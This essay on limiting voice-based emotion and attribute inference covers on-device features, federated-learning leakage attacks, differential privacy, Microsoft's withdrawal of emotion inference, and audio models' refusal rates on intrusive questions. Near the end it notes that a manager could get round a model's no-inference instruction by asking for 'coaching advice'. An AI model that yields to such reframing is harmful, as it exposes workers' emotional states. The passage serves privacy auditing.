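How much these methods help depends on what the recipient needs. To answer "What's the weather tomorrow?", a voice assistant needs only the words, which don't reveal the speaker's mood, so the user would lose very little if a synthetic voice repeated the question. A therapist needs to hear the patient's real voice, so altering the recording is not a good substitute for controlling who else receives it.

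If the retailer's supplier needs to find out why customers call, it can work from re-spoken calls or transcripts. It would also have to stop scoring emotion, because its software would still assign an emotion to each synthetic voice. A customer who sounded sad on the phone might appear in the retailer's records as happy or angry.

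## Can a system infer, send and keep less?

A retailer that alters its recordings still has to send them to its supplier. It could instead analyze the audio on the agent's own computer and send only the result, or choose a product that never estimates emotion. Keeping the audio on the computer mainly protects the customer from the supplier. The retailer can still learn her mood unless the software stops inferring it.

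### What leaves the device

When software on a phone or laptop analyses a voice and then deletes the audio, the supplier never holds the words or anything it could turn into a voiceprint. Nobody can run a newer depression detector on the audio later, and a thief who breaks into the supplier's servers will find no recordings.

The device usually still sends a score. A thief would need software to estimate from a recording whether the caller was depressed, but could simply read the line "customer 4471, depression 0.81". The score contains far less information than the audio, but it may be what the caller most wanted to hide. MorphCast's Zoom add-on, for example, discards the video but keeps the scores.

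How much a score exposes also depends on who receives it and how often. A system that scores anger every second produces 360 scores in a six-minute call, enough to show which remark upset the caller. A single alert on the agent's screen, erased after the call, reveals much less. A smartwatch can show its wearer her own mood without sending it to anyone else.

Some devices with microphones don't need to analyse the speaker. A cough-monitoring app only has to recognise coughs, but if it receives raw audio, it can also estimate the user's age, gender and ethnicity. *FeatureSense* (Chhaglani, Gomasta and colleagues, 2025) describes a software library that gives such apps up to 35 measurements of each half-second of audio, such as loudness and the proportion of silence, instead of the sound itself. The library leaves out pitch and the resonances of the vocal tract, which help to identify speakers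 and vowels. The researchers also removed two groups of measurements that revealed gender.

A developer can shorten the list further. The library gives each feature *i* a usefulness score *u*ᵢ for the task and a leakage score *p*ᵢ, which measures how much the feature helps a classifier guess the speaker's age, gender and ethnicity. It then decides whether to keep each feature (*x*ᵢ = 1) or drop it (*x*ᵢ = 0) so as to maximise

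Σ (α*u*ᵢ − (1 − α)*p*ᵢ)*x*ᵢ

within a time limit. At α = 1 only usefulness counts, and lower values give more weight to privacy. The table shows the results for cough detection, with some percentages calculated from the changes that the paper reports.

| What the app receives | Accuracy at detecting coughs | Accuracy at guessing ethnicity (chance is 33%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full audio | 86.1% | 66.1% |
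| 35 features (α = 1) | 85.3% | 38.9% |
| 6 features (α = 0.3) | 79.4% | 24.5% |

Using 35 features instead of audio removed most of the ethnicity information and lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. The last figure is below chance, which probably reflects the test data rather than extra protection. Computing all the features took about 39 milliseconds on a Raspberry Pi, so a cheap device could do it continuously.

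These results cover demographic traits, not emotion. Chhaglani and colleagues expect the library might not work for emotion detection, but they did not test whether an attacker could recover emotion from its features. The library keeps loudness, which emotion software uses, and jitter, which some studies link to depression. A company that wanted to use it to hide its users' moods would need to run that test first.

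The current version is also a program that developers can choose not to use. An app with microphone access can still record everything unless the phone's operating system gives apps the features and withholds the audio. The researchers plan to build such a version.

### Sending model updates instead of recordings

Developers who want to improve a speech model need examples of speech. Federated learning lets them train on people's recordings without collecting them:

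1. A server sends the current model to many devices.
2. Each device trains its copy on its own user's recordings.
3. The device sends back the updated model, or just the changes to its internal numbers, but no audio.
4. The server averages the updates into a new model and starts again.

Tsouvalas, Ozcelebi and Meratnia (2022), in *Privacy-preserving Speech Emotion Recognition through Semi-Supervised Federated Learning*, used federated learning to train an emotion recogniser. People rarely label their own recordings by emotion, so the system also learned from unlabelled audio on the devices. It could work with as little as 10 per cent of the data labelled.

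An update can still reveal something about the recordings that produced it. *Personal Attribute Leakage in Federated Speech Models* (Al-Ali, Ghavamipour and colleagues, October 2025) tested an attack by someone who runs the server and examines the models that devices send back. To find out whether a user was calm or angry, the attacker first trains copies of the original model on public recordings of calm and angry speech, one recording per copy. The attacker then summarises each copy by the mean, spread, minimum and maximum of every block of numbers in it, which reduces 244 million numbers to 1,916. Finally, the attacker averages the summaries for each emotion and assigns the user the emotion whose average is closest to the summary of the user's model.

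The researchers attacked three speech recognisers, so users in this scenario would only have been helping to improve a transcription program. Each test had two possible answers, so guessing would be right about half the time. Dysarthria is slurred or weak speech caused by poor muscle control.

| What the attacker inferred | Wav2Vec2 | HuBERT | Whisper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male or female | 64% | 63% | 46% |
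| Aged 18–24 or 35–44 | 100% | 97% | 94% |
| Native or non-native accent | 100% | 80% | 93% |
| Dysarthria or none | 59% | 76% | 81% |
| Calm or angry | 52% | 67% | 83% |
| Happy or sad | 50% | 54% | 75% |
| Calm or fearful | 46% | 48% | 73% |

Age and accent leaked from all three models. Emotion leaked mainly from Whisper, while Wav2Vec2 revealed almost nothing about it. Each emotion test used only 48 clips, in which 24 actors each spoke the same sentence with two emotions, so 83 per cent means about 40 correct answers. Each user's update also came from a single clip. A real update might combine many recordings made in different moods, which would make it harder to tell how the user felt on one occasion.

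Al-Ali and colleagues suggest that a trait leaks when the original model was trained on few examples of it, because the model then has to change more. They tested this for accents by training Wav2Vec2 on 137 extra recordings of ten accents before the attack. This cut the attack's success rate at identifying each of those accents from at least 90 per cent to no more than 20 per cent. Accents missing from the extra recordings still leaked.

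This explanation fits accents well but is less convincing for emotion. Whisper was trained on 680,000 hours of varied speech, and Wav2Vec2 on 960 hours of audiobooks. Whisper's training data therefore probably included much more emotional speech, yet Whisper leaked emotion the most.

Gender hardly leaked in this study, but it can leak in other systems. In *User-Level Differential Privacy against Attribute Inference Attack of Speech Emotion Recognition*, Feng, Peri and Narayanan (2022) attacked small federated emotion models with a neural network and inferred users' gender with 78 to 93 per cent accuracy. The difference may come from the models or from the stronger attack. Either way, a developer has to test the system it plans to release.

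### Adding noise to the updates

Devices can make such attacks harder by adding random noise to their updates. Differential privacy measures how much protection the noise gives. Suppose *D* and *D′* are two sets of training data that differ only in one person's data. A training method *M* is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set of possible results *S*,

Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε · Pr[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*] + δ

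The number ε (epsilon) limits how much one person's data can change the probability of any result. The number δ (delta) is an allowance for cases in which this limit fails, so it should be tiny. Leaving δ aside, including a person's recordings can make a result at most about 1.1 times as likely at ε = 0.1, 2.7 times at ε = 1 and 22,000 times at ε = 10, so smaller values of ε protect that person better. Some versions of the definition protect a single recording instead of everything a person contributed, which is weaker protection.

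To meet the definition, a device first shrinks any update above a fixed size to limit each person's influence. It then adds noise. In the method that Feng and colleagues used, halving ε requires twice as much noise. The table shows their results for one of the two sets of speech features they tried on the IEMOCAP collection, with an attacker who saw one update per user. Guessing would give 25 per cent for emotion and 50 per cent for gender.

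| ε | Emotions recognised | Gender inferred by the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | 63.4% | 90.7% |
| 50 | 61.5% | 60.4% |
| 25 | 60.6% | 53.2% |
| 10 | 60.0% | 51.9% |
| 5 | 54.6% | 48.9% |

At ε = 10, the attacker did little better than guessing, and the emotion model lost only 3.4 percentage points. However, the protection weakened when the attacker saw more updates from the same person. With every update available at ε = 50, the attacker inferred gender with 82.3 per cent accuracy in one test. The theory predicts this because the limits add up, so ten results that each satisfy ε = 5 together guarantee only ε = 50. At ε = 10 and below, the extra updates helped this attacker little.

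The experiment is good evidence that noise can defeat this particular attack, but the mathematical guarantee behind it is very weak. Feng and colleagues set δ to 0.5, and at that value the definition would allow a system that published a person's data half the time, so a stronger attacker might recover much more.

In *Empirical Analysis of Asynchronous Federated Learning on Heterogeneous Devices*, Mohammadi, Symeonidis and colleagues (2025) used a far stricter δ of 0.00001. Their emotion recogniser, trained on five small computers, reached 75 per cent accuracy without noise. When every device contributed equally, accuracy fell by 6.0 per cent at ε = 26.6, 7.9 per cent at ε = 6.0 and 11.5 per cent at ε = 1.6.

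Training is slow when every device contributes equally, because fast devices have to wait for slow ones. Letting each device send updates whenever it was ready made training about nine times faster but protected users unequally. In one setting, the fastest device sent so many updates that its ε reached 35.1, compared with 6.8 for the slowest. The slowest device had a stronger privacy guarantee but lost more accuracy. If phones worked the same way, people with new phones would get a better model but less privacy than people with old ones.

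None of this stops the finished model from inferring emotions. Differential privacy protects the people whose recordings trained the model, by making the model nearly the same with or without any one person's recordings. A call centre can still use it to score a customer whose recordings were not in the training data, and better training makes her score more accurate.

Noise can protect that customer only if her own device adds it to the data before sending them. In *Can We Share Speech Data With Differential Privacy?*, this kind of noise meaningfully affected only emotion recognition, while accuracy at understanding spoken commands changed by less than 2.5 percentage points. A voice assistant could therefore accept noisy speech and still understand commands about as accurately.

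### Microsoft's withdrawal of emotion inference

A supplier can also stop offering emotion inference. In June 2022 Microsoft announced that its Azure Face service, which other companies build into their own products, would no longer infer emotional states. It also withdrew estimates of gender, age, smiles, facial hair, hair and makeup. New customers lost access on 21 June 2022, and existing customers had until 30 June 2023 to stop using these features.

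Microsoft's reasons would apply to any supplier. It cited privacy, the lack of an agreed definition of "emotions", and the difficulty of generalising the link between facial expressions and emotional states across uses, regions and demographic groups. It also warned that customers could use predictions of emotion to stereotype people or unfairly deny them services.

Microsoft's withdrawal was only partial, as it kept the technology for accessibility products such as its app Seeing AI. Emotional AI's *Statement about Microsoft's new "Responsible AI Standard"* pointed out that the decision covered only the Azure Face services, and that Microsoft had made a much weaker commitment about other systems that infer emotions. Similarly, HireVue stopped analysing candidates' faces but not their words.

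Such a withdrawal still has some effect. Customers can no longer add emotion scores to a product just because a large supplier offers them, and competitors have to explain why they still sell what Microsoft considered too risky. But a determined customer can use open tools such as OpenFace 3.0 or Kintsugi's depression model.

### General models that answer on request

A company may no longer need a specialised product to infer emotions. Large audio language models accept a recording and a written question and reply in words, so a manager could upload a call and ask how the agent was feeling. Similar models analyse images and video. One of Zhang and colleagues' interviewees worried that if AI can easily infer personal information, ordinary people can too.

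*HearSay Benchmark* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) measured how often audio models answer intrusive questions. It tested 13 models on 22,064 clips, with questions about eight attributes, including health, income and weight, but not emotion. The table shows how often the models refused to answer.

| Model | Gender | Health | Income | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-Audio | 63% | 20% | 94% | 100% |
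| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2% | 13% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1% | 1% | 46% | 1% |
| Average of nine models classed as open-source | 1% | 10% | 20% | 11% |

GPT-4o-Audio always refused to guess a speaker's weight but answered most questions about health, which many people would consider more private. Among the open-source models, one accounted for nearly all the refusals on health. These results show that a model doesn't always refuse more often when the information is more sensitive, but all the models tested are older, so the results don't show how the latest ones behave.

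A model's correct answer may not be based on the audio. The open-source model MERaLION was right about income 52 per cent of the time, the second-best result. But Wang and colleagues found that the answers of weaker models, including MERaLION, hardly changed when there was no audio, so it may simply have given a common answer.

The same doubt applies to emotion. *A Survey of Large Audio Language Models* (Luo, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes LISTEN, a test that separates what people say from how they say it. Many models did little better than chance when the words gave no clue. In another test, VoxParadox, the words pointed to one answer and the voice to another, and models often gave the answer that matched the words.

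A general model that labels an agent "frustrated" may therefore have used only the transcript. The manager cannot easily tell whether it did, which matters because the EU's workplace ban does not cover inferences from text.

These models can also expose people who are not part of the conversation. Luo and colleagues report that models may fail to separate the main speaker from background voices, and so transcribe and analyse other people's private conversations. They found that research on defences focuses on stopping users from tricking models into harmful answers, and barely covers privacy.

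Wang and colleagues tested a simple defence on six models by adding an instruction not to infer personal attributes. The average refusal rate rose from 28 to almost 100 per cent for income and from 15 to 44 per cent for health, but stayed below 1 per cent for gender. Models differed widely. On health, StepAudio2's refusal rate rose from zero to 89 per cent, while MERaLION's stayed at zero.

Even a reliable instruction would protect people only from companies that choose to include it. A manager could also avoid a refusal by asking for "coaching advice" on the call, since a useful reply might mention that the agent sounded impatient. A model that refused every question about feelings would be less useful to a user who wants help understanding her own recording.

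A usage policy, which sets out what a provider's customers may do, can make finer distinctions, such as forbidding employee scoring while letting people analyse their own voices. The provider can suspend a customer who breaks the policy while using its servers, but it has little control over a model people have downloaded. Laboratories could also report refusal rates for emotion questions in their system cards, the documents that describe a model's abilities and safety tests. Those figures would be most useful if the tests included indirect requests, such as the one for coaching advice.

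### Inferring no more than the purpose needs

Data minimisation, an established principle of privacy law, limits the personal data an organisation collects and uses to what its purpose requires. In practice, the focus is often on collection, but a call centre that already records its calls can start scoring emotion without collecting anything new. Roemmich and Andalibi therefore call for policies that extend the principle to inferences. Under inference minimisation, a system should draw only the conclusions about a person that its purpose requires.

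Roemmich and Andalibi build on contextual integrity, a theory in which privacy depends on whether information flows according to the norms of its setting. For example, a patient expects to tell her doctor about her mood but does not expect her employer to learn of it. They argue that the theory should also include purpose, because their participants judged the same inference in the same setting differently depending on what it was for.

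As a design rule, inference minimisation starts from the task and asks for the least revealing output that would do the job:

| Purpose | Output that would be enough | Inferences to leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Find out why customers call | Topic of the call | All emotion scores |
| Warn an agent about a furious caller | One live alert, not stored | The agent's emotions, other moods, health |
| Compare two phone menus | Average over many calls | A score for each caller |
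| Monitor a patient's depression at her request | Score for her and her clinician | Personality, unrelated illnesses |

A company can define its purpose so broadly that every inference seems necessary under the rule, for example as "understanding our customers' feelings". Someone outside the product team therefore has to judge whether the purpose is acceptable. Even a model trained only to recognise words or faces may represent emotion internally. The rule cannot prevent this, but it can limit what the system reports, sends and stores.

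The engineering association IEEE has published a voluntary standard, IEEE 7014-2024, on ethical considerations in "emulated empathy". It covers systems that identify, respond to or simulate emotions, so it gives developers and auditors a common starting point. To find out whether a particular product infers too much, an auditor could run several tests:

- Record everything the device sends during a test call, and compare it with the outputs that the stated purpose needs.
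- Search databases and logs for emotion or health scores, including scores that no screen displays.
- Train a new classifier to recover emotion and health from the features the device sends, then test it on people who were not in its training data.
- For federated learning, ask for ε, δ and the number of updates from each person, check whether the guarantee covers a person or a single recording, and attack several updates together.
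- Ask a general model about emotion directly and indirectly, using recordings of the same words in different tones.
- Switch off the emotion score and measure whether the product does its job any worse.

The last test checks most directly whether an inference is necessary. If a retailer resolves complaints just as quickly without anger scores, it has no good reason to keep calculating them. If complaints take longer, the auditor still has to weigh the time saved by the scores against the exposure of every caller, and check whether a less revealing output would work as well. Most of these tests require access to the product and its data, so a customer on the phone could not run them.
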